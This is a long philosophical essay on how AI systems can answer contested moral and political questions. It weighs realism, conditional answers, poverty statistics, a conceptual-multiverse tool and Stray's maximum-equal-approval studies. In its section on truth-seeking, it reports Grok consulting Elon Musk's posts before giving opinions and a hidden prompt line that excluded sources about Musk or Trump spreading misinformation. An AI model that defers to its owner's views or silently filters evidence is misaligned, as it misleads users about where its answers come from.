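In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other. If they were equally creative, anyone more creative than Mozart would also be more creative than Michelangelo. But a slightly more creative Mozart doesn't seem more creative than Michelangelo, so the two aren't equally creative either.

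Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared in creativity. She imagines a hopeless painter, plainly less creative than Mozart, who improves in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. It would be odd if one tiny step made him impossible to compare with Mozart, so he must still be comparable when he reaches Michelangelo's level. Chang calls the relation between Mozart and Michelangelo parity, a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal.

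Critics notice that the second argument resembles the puzzle about how many grains make a heap, and some think "more creative" is merely vague. On their view, the accurate reply is that it is indeterminate who was more creative. Other philosophers hold that the two men are incomparable. On that view, as on Chang's, "Neither is better, and they are not equal" is true.

An AI system that gives this reply about two policies may therefore be reporting how they compare rather than dodging the question. One way to tell is to ask it what would settle the choice. If two policies are on a par, a small improvement to one won't settle it, but a large one will. A system that calls them on a par should be able to say what would be enough, such as evidence that most of the students admitted under one policy fail to graduate.

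### False balance

Realists complain that AI systems often write as though competing positions were equally well supported when they are not. A writer who gives two positions the same space and tone suggests that they have about the same support. If they don't, she has misled her readers, even if every sentence is accurate.

Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* describes a case involving Grok, the chatbot of Musk's AI company xAI. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler found that Grok's third version promoted fringe views on climate in a way that earlier versions had not. Many of the arguments, he said, "don't deserve any rehearing". When a reporter asked about the change, Grok replied that xAI had tried to make it "politically neutral", which could amplify minority views. (What a chatbot outputs about its own design is weak evidence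 of what its developer did.)

The complaint also applies to moral questions, since an even-handed survey of whether slavery was wrong would mislead a reader in the same way. But calling a balance false requires judging which side has the better case, and in the admissions debate each side is sure that its own case is better. The complaint is most convincing where people can check the evidence without first agreeing on values, so it is more convincing about the causes of global warming than about what governments should do in response. Even where one side is clearly wrong, a reader may need its argument to see why it fails, so it is often better to say how weak an argument is than to leave it out.

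### Truth-seeking as a design aim

Musk has said that he wants Grok to be maximally truth-seeking. In instructions placed ahead of users' questions, xAI told Grok to be extremely sceptical, not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, and to stick to "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality" (quoted in *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*). xAI published the instructions in May 2025, after somebody had altered them without authorisation. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that the company hoped publishing them would build trust in Grok as a truth-seeking system.

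In July 2025, days after xAI released Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this on his first attempt, as he describes in *Grok* (2025). He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and told it to reply in one word. Grok searched Musk's posts and answered "Israel". Its visible reasoning included the remark that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom *one should* support, Grok ran five searches and produced a table of arguments for each side, despite the one-word limit.

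Grok also searched for Musk's views when users didn't ask for its own opinion. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reports that it did so when asked "Should we colonize Mars?" The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that it did so for questions about abortion and immigration, but not for one about the best type of mango.

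Grok's instructions at the time were to look for sources that represented all parties to a controversy, and they didn't mention Musk. xAI explained that the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said. The company said this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis".

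These reports rest on a small number of conversations, and a model can answer the same question differently each time. They show that aiming for the truth doesn't give a model a method for finding it, though they don't show that an AI system cannot seek the truth. A model can look up measurements of how fast the sea is rising, but there is nothing comparable to look up when someone asks whom it supports in a war, and Grok searched for an opinion instead. An instruction to analyse the matter independently still doesn't specify which values to start from.

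Grok has also rejected framings. Dagens' *Elon Musk boasts Grok denies US was built on stolen land* reports that Musk praised a 2026 version for calling "stolen land" a "modern rhetorical slogan". ChatGPT's short answer to the same question was reportedly yes, while Claude called it contested. But when someone asked Grok separately, it reportedly answered that many historians and legal scholars describe much of the acquisition of land as theft, coercion or treaty violations. Rejecting a framing can be right, as it is for questions that assume the four humours exist, but if Grok rejects the word "stolen" in one conversation and relies on scholars who use "theft" in another, its rejection is poor evidence that the framing is wrong.

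In October 2026 a user asked Grok to remove the "fake gods" from a picture of Jesus among other deities, and it returned Jesus alone. Relevant's *Sam Altman Is ‘Very Uncomfortable’ With People Treating AI Like a Religion* (2026) reports that Grok then affirmed that he is the Son of God. But Townhall's *AI Model ‘Affirms’ the Gospel and Doubles Down* (2026) concedes other users' point that Grok would keep a different god if that god were in the centre of the picture. If they were right, the layout of the picture determined which god Grok treated as real.

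### There is no answer key

A developer can train a model to do arithmetic by checking its answers against the correct ones, but nobody has a list of correct answers to questions like whether universities should consider race in admissions. Delphi's accuracy score, for example, measured only how often its verdicts matched people's judgements.

The realist replies that a right answer can exist even when there is no answer key to check it against. There was an exact number of people alive on any given day in the year 1200, though nobody can find out what it was. People can also check parts of a moral answer, such as its factual claims, the validity of its argument, and whether the model applies the same principle when the parties swap places. These checks catch bad answers, but two answers can pass all of them and still conflict because they start from different values.

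People's ratings measure how correct an answer seems to them, so they are an imperfect substitute for an answer key. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) had Americans rate moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. The participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

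Newer work shows how far such ratings can drift from accuracy. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated a human or an AI adviser that was either helpful or only sometimes helpful. These are some of the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Adviser | Persuasive | Reliable | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, mixed help | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
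| Human, helpful | 4.5 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| AI, mixed help | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| AI, helpful | 6.0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

The AI adviser with a mixed record seemed more persuasive than the helpful human, although participants rated it less correct. The groups were small (53 to 78 people), but the gap in persuasiveness was large. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, and that even inconsistent AI advice can sway moral judgements.

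People can approve of the advice without acting on it or wanting a machine to decide. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed what participants did when money or another incentive was at stake. In a study of 302 people, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found that the average preference for AI was 46.9 for checking compliance with moral rules, but 34.5 for making moral decisions. Many participants thought that moral decisions are emotional, subjective and complex, and therefore need humans.

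A high rating shows that an answer convinced the people who rated it. In 1750, many readers would have rated an elegant defence of slavery highly. Developers also train AI models to produce answers that people rate highly, so a high rating for AI advice may show only that the training worked.

### Equally informed people disagree

Two philosophers can know all the same studies and arguments about admissions and still reach opposite conclusions. If there is a right answer, at least one of them is wrong, and no one can tell which from their learning or intelligence.

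Realists have several replies to the objection that lasting disagreement rules out a right answer. People who seem equally well placed to judge often aren't, because one of them has more at stake or has never seriously imagined being in the other's position. Scientists have also disagreed for decades about questions that turned out to have answers. If the options are on a par, two people can choose differently without either making a mistake. The objection may also undermine itself, because informed philosophers disagree about whether lasting disagreement rules out a truth, and if it does, there is no truth about that question either.

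These replies work well against someone who says there is no answer, but they give much less support to someone who claims to know what it is. A person who learns that equally careful people reject her view has some reason to be less sure of it. The same is true of a model trained on the writings of all sides, since its training data includes the views of an enormous number of such people. The realist can still want a verdict from an AI system, but on many disputed questions the system should give it with low confidence.

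### Whoever certifies the truth sets the framing

A company that trains a model to tell the truth has to decide what counts as true. Fortune (2025) reported in February that Grok's instructions had for a time included a line telling it to ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed a recent hire from OpenAI, and said that Musk was not involved and that the company removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. A user who asked who spread misinformation would have received an answer based on the remaining sources, with no sign that others had been excluded. A government that demands truth-seeking AI could gain the same kind of power over what counts as true.

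A developer can also set the framing by deciding what counts as an obstacle to the truth. In July 2025 xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok afterwards posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

The realist answers that every policy gives somebody this power. A company decides which sides there are when its chatbot surveys both sides, and which questions are too controversial when its chatbot declines to answer. Anyone who makes the obvious complaint about the February instruction, that it hid relevant evidence, also assumes that there was a truth for the evidence to bear on. The sensible remedy is to let many people check the certifier's work, which is roughly what happened in this case because xAI had let users read the instructions.

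This seems right, but a line of instructions is unusually easy to check, and it is much harder to trace how thousands of human preferences shaped a model during training. Even complete openness about a developer's values wouldn't show that those values were right. The supporter and the opponent of race-conscious admissions would each still want to know which values a particular answer relied on, and whether their own values would have led to a different one.

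## The view that an answer is meaningful once it states what it assumes

People who hold the conditional view think that a respondent can answer a question with a disputed framing by saying what the answer assumes. A conditional answer states what it takes the question to mean and which things it takes to matter, and it explains how the answer would change under another framing. Suppose someone asks an AI system whether the admissions policy discriminates against white applicants. It could reply that the policy does if any use of race counts as discrimination. If only an unjustified use counts, the answer depends on whether repairing past wrongs justifies the policy's use of race. A supporter and an opponent of the policy can both accept this reply and see where they disagree.

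The conditional view requires people to agree only on what follows from each framing. This is usually much easier than agreeing on the framing itself, which the sceptic thinks they must do before the question has an answer. The conditional view is also compatible with realism, because one of the framings may be right even if the respondent doesn't say which. Its philosophical support comes mostly from work on matters of taste and on vague words.

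### Disagreement without a mistake

Max Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, considers cases where one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. Olivia believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity believes that Picasso is better. Both know the paintings well and have thought about them, and it seems that neither ought to change her mind. But there is a short argument that one of them must be wrong:

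1. Suppose Matisse is better. Then Felicity believes something untrue.
2. Suppose he isn't. Then Olivia believes something untrue.
3. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
4. So, either way, one of them has made a mistake.

A realist can accept the conclusion and add that nobody may ever find out who is wrong. Kölbel objects that this ignores a difference that people recognise in practice. Two people who disagree about how many others are in the room should look again, because at least one of them has miscounted, but nobody thinks there is anything to recheck when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty. A milder realist says that Olivia and Felicity both judged exactly as they should have, although one of them ended up with a false belief. But it is hard to see how a way of judging can be flawless if it leads a careful, well-informed person to a false belief.

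Perhaps Olivia only means that she prefers Matisse, and Felicity that she prefers Picasso. Then both are right, but they no longer disagree, which *Relativism and Disagreement* calls "the problem of lost disagreement". Kölbel gives the example of someone who believes on Monday that Matisse is better, looks at more paintings on Tuesday, and has changed his mind by Wednesday. He now thinks his Monday belief was false, but it is still true that he preferred Matisse on Monday. So believing that Matisse is better is different from believing that one prefers Matisse.

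Kölbel would change the third step. On his account, each person has a perspective that determines which claims are true for them, and it is a mistake to believe something that is not true in one's own perspective. "Matisse is better" can be true in Olivia's perspective and false in Felicity's. People can't simply pick a perspective, since someone who finds anchovies disgusting would be mistaken to believe that they are tasty. For some questions, such as how many chairs are in a room, the rules for using the words require everyone to agree, so if two people disagree, one of them must be wrong.

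John MacFarlane (2005), in *Making Sense of Relative Truth*, holds that the truth of some claims can depend on the situation of the person assessing them, as well as that of the person making them. He calls such claims assessment-sensitive. This view affects when people should take back what they said. Suppose someone says of an unborn baby, "It might be a boy," and the baby is a girl. MacFarlane, in *Précis of Assessment Sensitivity*, argues that the speaker ought to retract the claim, even though it wasn't wrong to make it. Someone who thinks the claim was only about what the speaker knew at the time sees nothing to retract. It isn't obvious that ordinary speakers agree with MacFarlane, since many would insist that it might have been a boy.

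If either account applies to fairness, an AI system that tells all its users that race-conscious admissions are fair says something true for some of them and false for others. The conditional answer "If fairness requires ignoring race, race-conscious admissions are unfair" is true for all of them, whatever they think fairness requires.

The case is weaker for moral questions than for taste. Kölbel lists moral value as a candidate for faultless disagreement, but he mostly uses examples of taste because the intuition is strongest there. When one friend wants to torment a cat and the other objects, hardly anyone would say that neither is mistaken. People disagree about whether the admissions debate is more like this disagreement or the one about sardines. However, the conditional view doesn't depend on relativism, because a realist who is unsure which framing is right also has a reason to say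 what follows from each.

Conditional answers can also leave a disagreement unresolved, even when they identify its source. Supporters and opponents of a policy that considers race can both accept that the policy is unfair if fairness requires ignoring race, and still disagree about whether fairness requires that.

### What is true on every reading

Some claims need no condition because they are true on every reading. Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) proposed that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it completely precise. This approach, called supervaluationism, is meant to avoid pedantry. In Fine's words, "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means".

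His example is a blob on the border between pink and red. Some ways of making the words precise count it as pink and others as red, so "The blob is pink" and "The blob is red" are each neither true nor false. But all of these ways make "The blob is pink or red" true and "The blob is pink and red" false. So a combined claim can be definitely true or false even though neither of its parts is.

The same can happen with a contested concept. Political scientists may disagree about whether a country where one party wins every free election is a democracy. But they can all agree that if it is, so is an otherwise identical country whose ruling party once lost and stepped down.

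Many disputed questions are closer to ambiguous than vague, because the person asking can say which measure or meaning she intended. Fine treats ambiguous sentences similarly, as true if they are true on every meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* credits Michael Tye with the objection that this shows only that the sentence would be true if someone settled what it meant. The objection makes little difference to the person asking, because she still learns something that holds whatever she meant.

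A more practical difficulty is that some claims are true on every reading only because each reading is precise. Any precise definition of "child" implies a day on which a person stops being one, but no single day is correct under every definition. Likewise, "There is an exact income at which people stop being poor" is true under every poverty line, but only because every line is exact. A respondent should leave out such claims, since they reflect the method and the reader learns nothing about poverty from them.

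### The view as a procedure

Let F be the set of defensible framings of a question. Each framing is a list of choices, such as a measure, a time span or a ranking of values. A respondent can then follow these steps:

1. List the framings in F.
2. Work out the answer under each one.
3. Report as firm any claim that is true under every framing in F.
4. For any other claim that matters to the question, name the choices on which it turns. A claim turns on a choice if two framings in F that differ only in that choice disagree about whether the claim is true.

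Statisticians do something similar in a multiverse analysis, in which they run every defensible version of an analysis and report how the result varies. A choice may matter only under some framings, as the poverty example shows.

### Is extreme poverty falling?

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than a fixed amount a day, after adjusting for differences in prices between countries. In June 2025 it raised this amount from $2.15 to $3.00. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) explains that the new line is the median of the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries. The median was Burkina Faso's line of $3.04, which the Bank rounded. New price data alone would have raised the old line to about $2.50. Most of the other $0.50 came from higher national lines. Several countries had improved their surveys, for instance by counting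 more of the food people eat outside the home, and had raised their lines to match.

The update raised the Bank's estimate of the number of extremely poor people in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million. As the research site Our World in Data (2025) points out, this doesn't mean that the world got poorer. The two figures use different poverty lines for the same year, so someone comparing an old report with a new one could easily mistake the change for a rise in poverty. A defensible framing has to use one poverty line throughout, just as supervaluationists have to make a word precise in the same way everywhere in a sentence.

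The Bank also publishes higher lines, including one of $8.30, which is typical of upper-middle-income countries. The table below compares 1990 with 2022. For the two lower lines, the 1990 count is the 2022 count plus the Bank's estimate of how many people escaped extreme poverty. The shares are based on a world population of 5.3 billion in 1990 and 8 billion in 2022.

| Poverty line | Number in 1990 | Number in 2022 | Share in 1990 | Share in 2022 |
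|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.15 (old) | 2.0 billion | 713 million | 38% | 9% |
| $3.00 (new) | 2.3 billion | 838 million | 44% | 10% |
| $8.30 | 3.7 billion | 3.8 billion | 70% | 48% |

The share of people below the line fell under all three framings, so that claim holds whichever of them is used. The choice between $2.15 and $3.00 affects how many people count as poor but not whether poverty fell. The $3.00 line makes the progress look greater, with 1.5 billion people escaping extreme poverty instead of 1.3 billion, because it added more people to the 1990 estimate than to the 2022 one.

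The choice between share and headcount matters only at $8.30 a day, where the share of people below the line fell by about 22 percentage points while their number rose by about 100 million. This belongs in the answer only if $8.30 is a defensible line for *extreme* poverty. The World Bank doesn't use it that way, but it has called $3 a day "an extremely low bar" in a blog post, and someone who agrees may think the lower lines leave out most of the people who should count as extremely poor.

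The answer also depends heavily on the time span. Extreme poverty has fallen enormously since 1990, but "Is extreme poverty falling?" is a question about the present, and the World Bank describes recent progress as close to a standstill. The Bank's *Measuring Poverty* puts around 1 in 10 people in extreme poverty today, and the Bank projects 9% in 2030.

The answer may also change if poverty is defined in relative terms. The Bank publishes a "societal" measure, with a poverty line that changes with each country's income. The figures in the table don't measure relative poverty, because each row applies one fixed line to both years.

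Even so, relative standards affect where the Bank sets its fixed lines. Sherwood News says the line rose to $3.00 partly because national lines rose with countries' average incomes. The World Bank attributes the rise to better surveys and says the countries had not suddenly become richer. But it accepts that rising standards may have pushed up the lines for middle-income countries, many of which use relative measures of poverty.

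Putting this together, an AI system could reply as follows:

> Extreme poverty has fallen a great deal since 1990, both as a share of the world's population and in numbers, but it is now falling very slowly. This is true on both the old and the new World Bank line. If you count everyone below $8.30 a day, the share has fallen since 1990 but the number has risen slightly. If you mean people who are poor compared with others in their country, you need different figures.

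This is short enough for a chatbot, and a reader who rejects one framing can still use the rest.

### The conceptual multiverse

Most questions about values have nothing like the official statistics on poverty. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a system that shows how the answers to such questions depend on the choices behind them. Their main example is "Should we fear death?" A chatbot might reply that the fear is natural but not useful, which answers a different question, whether fearing death is useful. Another might list several philosophers' views without showing why they disagreed.

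The system divides the path to an answer into decisions, each with several options. The first decision might be how to approach the question. A user who starts by asking whether death takes away something valuable may next specify the loss, for example as all the experience the person would otherwise have had. This path can lead to the answer that death is worth fearing because of that loss. A path that starts from what it is like to face death might lead to the answer that fearing death is a misunderstanding, because death gives life its urgency and meaning. The user can change any earlier choice, or pick an answer and see the choices that lead to it.

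Three agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task, create this tree of decisions. All of them run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the company Anthropic. The first agent generates the tree, the second checks it, and the third repairs whatever failed. There are six checks:

- **Unambiguity:** each step has one clear result.
- **Faithfulness:** an option describes everything that choosing it commits the user to.
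- **Distinctness:** the options at a decision really differ.
- **Consistency:** no option contradicts an earlier choice.
- **Completeness:** no plausible option is missing.
- **Continuity:** each question follows naturally from what came before.

Repairs can create new faults, such as when making a vague step more specific commits the user to more than the option says. Ye and colleagues adjusted the system with help from a philosophy professor, a poet and a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. On test cases they had held back, the checks matched the experts' verdicts 91% of the time.

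They then tried it on 15 students, five in each of the three fields. The philosophy students each chose a question, discussed it with ChatGPT for up to 20 minutes, and wrote a short essay. They then used the multiverse for up to 20 minutes and revised the essay. One student who had argued that two things can be indistinguishable without being identical reversed that answer. Another remained certain that we should fear death, but separated the readings of the question before answering the intended one. Two changed a definition or a conclusion, and one added open questions.

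The alignment students described how an AI assistant should respond to a contentious request, first after ranking four sample answers and again after exploring a multiverse. One student considered a request to explain why skin-whitening products are popular in some Asian countries. The student's first ideal answer led with the harm these products do. The revised one gave the historical and commercial background and asked which aspect interested the person. Two of the five students changed their ideal answer, and the other three added reasons, considerations or an offer of help. Three students became more confident and two became less confident. One of those two explained that "the fact that I've gotten more clarity makes me less confident".

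Four of the five poetry students said they had learned something about poetry from the multiverse, and none said the same of ChatGPT. But this is weak evidence for conditional answers, because they learned mostly by reading many finished poems, not by following the decisions behind them.

The study can't show that the multiverse caused the changes, because every student used it second and no comparison group spent the extra time on more ChatGPT use or more sample answers. Nobody judged whether the revised essays were better. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that five students and one expert per field are too few to generalize from, and that they couldn't separate the effects of the generation, the checks and the interface. The same model also generated and checked the decisions. The completeness check passes when the model can't produce a plausible missing option, and a model may well overlook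 the same option twice.

### Who chooses the framings

The most obvious objection to the conditional view is that choosing which framings to include is itself a framing. Supervaluationism has the same gap, since Fine officially leaves the word "admissible" undefined. The philosophy professor who worked with Ye and colleagues said that philosophers mainly argue about which questions are worth asking and which inferences are legitimate, and much less about how to proceed once those are settled.

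This is a serious objection because the choice of F determines what counts as firm. Adding a framing to F can make a firm claim conditional, but never the reverse. Someone can therefore make a claim look certain by leaving out the framings on which it fails, or cast doubt on it by adding some. For example, "Slavery was wrong" is no longer firm if F includes a framing on which some people's interests count for nothing.

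So the conditional view relies on some of the realist's judgements. A respondent can exclude framings that contradict themselves or that presuppose something false, such as the theory of the four humours. But excluding a framing because its values are indefensible takes a moral judgement, which people may dispute.

Defenders can reply that a conditional answer at least shows readers that a framing was chosen, which they may not realise from a single unconditional answer. A reader who thinks the respondent has left out an important framing can add it and see what changes. This is roughly what happened when the World Bank changed its poverty line and still found that extreme poverty had fallen since 1990.

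That reply doesn't help people who object to a framing being listed at all. An abolitionist would have objected to presenting the slaveholder's framing as one of two defensible options. Some opponents and some supporters of race-conscious admissions feel the same way about each other's framings.

### Too many conditions

Three poverty lines, two measures and two time spans give 12 framings. A question with ten independent yes-or-no choices has 1,024 framings. The trees that Ye and colleagues generated averaged 60 decisions and 140 answers in philosophy, 173 and 394 in alignment, and 464 and 632 in poetry. One philosophy student found the multiverse "overwhelming", another worried about "losing the plot", and a poetry student felt "cluttered".

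A respondent doesn't have to report every framing, however, only the choices that change the answer. The answer about poverty covers the difference between $2.15 and $3.00 in one short sentence. One of the alignment students noticed that a whole set of answers depended on the same flawed assumption, and wanted to reject them all at once. Good conditional answers likewise group framings by the assumptions they share.

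Stating assumptions works less well when many choices matter, because the respondent has to pick the most important ones, and people can dispute that selection too. The conditions may also contain disputed words. For example, "if only an unjustified use of race counts as discrimination" leaves open what would justify it, and answering that may require another condition. A respondent who waited until every word was beyond dispute would never answer, so it seems sensible to stop once the person asking understands the conditions well enough to say which of them she accepts.

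### When someone has to decide

A list of conditions can help a minister who has to spend an aid budget, even if it seems useless to her, because sometimes every framing supports the same decision. According to the World Bank, its goal of reducing extreme poverty to 3% or less by 2030 was already out of reach under the old poverty line and is further out of reach under the new one. A minister who wants to know whether current efforts are enough to meet that goal doesn't have to choose between the lines.

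Even when the decision depends on the framing, the person asking can often specify the framing. If the minister says she cares about the number of people living on less than $8.30 a day, the respondent can tell her that this number was slightly higher in 2022 than in 1990. If she has no view, the respondent can choose a default and say so. The Bank itself uses the $3.00 line as the default in its main reports, but it also publishes estimates based on the earlier prices, and its online platform lets people set their own lines.

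A default of $3.00 is fairly harmless because hardly anyone feels wronged by it. An admissions officer who has to decide whether to consider race is in a harder position. She gains little from hearing that she shouldn't if fairness requires ignoring race, since she may be unable to decide whether it does. If the AI system then uses a default, it takes one side of the dispute, and people on the other side will want to know why it didn't choose theirs.

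## The view that a good answer is one the opposing sides can accept

Proceduralists think an AI system can avoid the complaint that it has taken a side by giving an answer both sides find acceptable. On this view, an answer about race-conscious admissions is good if a supporter and an opponent can each agree that it treats their position fairly, even if they still disagree about the policy and about the word "discriminate". Similarly, both parties in a court case can accept the judge's summary while each still hopes to win.

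### Reasons that other people can accept

The political philosopher John Rawls gave this view its best-known foundation. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he observed that people in a free society who reason carefully and in good faith still arrive at different religions, philosophies and moral outlooks. They do so because the evidence is complex, they weigh the same considerations differently, and they have had different experiences. Rawls called this reasonable pluralism and thought that a state could end it only by oppression.

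He concluded that citizens should justify their political positions to each other with public reasons. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, describes these as arguments and evidence that any citizen could reasonably accept. An official who defends an admissions policy by quoting scripture gives people of other faiths no reason to accept it. If she instead says the policy gives applicants from poor schools a fairer chance, her opponents can accept that this is a good reason and still think other reasons outweigh it.

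Rawls's reasonable pluralism is a weaker claim than Berlin's value pluralism. Berlin held that there are several real values, while Rawls held only that reasonable people will disagree about values. That could be true even if one of them is right about everything, so a realist can accept the procedural view as a way to live with disagreements that people can't settle.

Iason Gabriel, a researcher at Google DeepMind, applied these ideas to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that because people reasonably disagree about values, developers should look for fair principles that people with different outlooks could endorse. They don't have to find the true moral theory and build it into their systems. They might start from what those outlooks already share, such as a belief in basic human rights. They might ask which principles people would choose if they didn't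 know their own place in society, a condition Rawls called the veil of ignorance. Or they might combine people's actual preferences by a fair method, such as a vote.

A vote records what people actually accept, whereas Rawls asked what reasonable people could accept. The difference matters because people sometimes reject good reasons out of spite and accept bad ones out of loyalty. Researchers can measure actual acceptance with a survey, but then they have no obvious ground for ignoring unreasonable people's objections.

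### Wikipedia's precedent

Wikipedia's volunteers have long worked to a standard of this kind, the "neutral point of view". The policy, which Stray quotes, treats fairness as an empirical matter. Editors should ask whether all the major participants in a dispute could agree that an article presents their views accurately and as completely as the context permits. The participants don't have to agree with each other. An article on abortion can meet the standard if it attributes each position to the people who hold it and describes it in terms they recognise.

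The standard is harder to apply to a chatbot than to Wikipedia for two reasons. Wikipedia's editors can argue over a sentence for months, but a chatbot has to answer any question immediately. The editors also give each view space according to its prominence in reliable published sources. That rule excludes many popular errors, and a survey of the public has no comparable rule.

### Maximum equal approval

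Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to turn Wikipedia's policy into something that people could measure. He called the result maximum equal approval: the best answer is the one that wins the highest approval that opposing sides can give equally. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define it formally. For a question with two sides, the procedure is:

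1. Show each possible answer to people on both sides. Let s₁ be the average approval on one side and s₂ the average on the other, both on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Discard an answer if some other answer does at least as well with both sides and better with one of them. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier.
3. From the frontier, choose the answer with the smallest gap between s₁ and s₂.

Suppose someone asks whether universities should consider race in admissions, and a developer tests four answers. These scores are invented:

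| Answer | Supporters (s₁) | Opponents (s₂) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the case for the policy | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Makes the case against it | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Makes both cases | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Refuses to answer | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

The answer that makes both cases wins because it has the smallest gap of the three answers on the frontier. The refusal has no gap, but it isn't on the frontier because both sides prefer the answer that makes both cases.

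In theory there is exactly one best point. If people could test every possible answer, the frontier would be roughly a continuous downward-sloping curve, because any answer on it that pleases one side more must please the other less. If supporters prefer the answer at one end and opponents the answer at the other, the curve crosses the line s₁ = s₂ once. With only a few answers, the choice can depend on how the developer measures balance. Suppose a shorter version of the answer that makes both cases scores 0.64 with supporters and 0.67 with opponents. Its gap is smaller than the original's, at 0.03, but its lower score is 0.64 and the original's is 0.66, so a developer who wanted to raise the lower score would keep the original.

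Whether people accept an answer may also depend on what they are asked. In 2025 Stray proposed asking people whether an answer fairly represents their view among others, and counting the percentage who say yes. The later study mainly asked whether they approved of the answer. Someone could think an answer represents her view fairly but still disapprove of it because it includes her opponents' view at all.

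Stray and colleagues give two main reasons for equal approval. The first is a veil-of-ignorance argument that a person who didn't know which side she was on would not want an answer that favoured either. The second is that the purpose of neutrality is to earn trust, an idea they take from conflict mediation, where a mediator needs the trust of both sides. If each faction trusts only its own AI system, people may lose any shared source of information. So even if complete neutrality is impossible, as some researchers argue, an answer that both sides trust is still valuable.

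They think an AI system can be neutral and still change people's minds. A developer could train a model to have no effect on how people vote, but the model would then have to withhold the facts that might persuade them. They think people should be able to find out if one side has better arguments.

### Testing it on 20 American issues

Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 issues in US politics, including abortion, gun control, immigration and affirmative action. For each issue, they chose a standard poll question and sorted people into two sides by their answers. They also took ten questions per issue from Reddit posts and lightly edited them. Two of the ten were neutral, and the rest leaned mildly or strongly towards one side or the other. One question on affirmative action was "Why isn't affirmative action racist?"

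The researchers collected eight responses to each of these 200 questions, or 1,600 in all. Five were default responses, written without any instruction about stance, from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote a response for each side and a balanced one. The balanced response opened by acknowledging several perspectives, gave each side a paragraph of the same length, and closed with the trade-offs. The responses had a target or limit of 150 words.

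The 7,434 US participants each read four responses on different issues without knowing which model had written them. They rated their agreement with seven statements about each response, which produced 208,152 ratings. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response", with strong disagreement scored as 0, neither agreement nor disagreement as 0.5, and strong agreement as 1. The table shows the average scores and the number of issues on which each type of response came closest to maximum equal approval.

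| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| GPT, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |

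The balanced response was best on 60% of the issues. On every issue, at least one type of response scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best types reached 0.70 on hate speech and school vouchers, while abortion and healthcare were harder. Grok's default response was almost as even as the balanced one on average, but it was on the Pareto frontier for only one issue because both sides usually preferred another type of response. It also leaned towards the liberal side on abortion and the conservative side on deportation, which its average doesn't show.

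Stray and colleagues describe these as high rates of approval, which is generous. A score of 0.60 is an average rating, not the share of people who approved, and it is closer to "neither agree nor disagree" (0.5) than to "agree" (0.75). About 19 people rated each response, so the average for a type of response across an issue's ten questions is more reliable than the score for any single response. Still, each side rated the balanced response far higher than the case for the other side, and the two sides rated the balanced response almost equally.

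On average, when people read a balanced response instead of one that argued for their own side, approval fell by less than 10% on each side, and agreement that the response was fair fell by no more than 2%. But conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all.

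Approval was also significantly lower when the question was politically or emotionally charged, especially for the default responses. This is the study's most direct evidence about disputed framings, since many of the charged questions assume something the other side rejects. One asks supporters of banning trans women from the Olympics what happened to all the gold medals they had expected these athletes to win, but many supporters never expected this. Accepting the premise annoys them, while correcting it may annoy people who share the asker's view. About a quarter of the people who strongly disliked a default response complained that it ignored the asker's perspective or context, a category that includes dismissing the premise.

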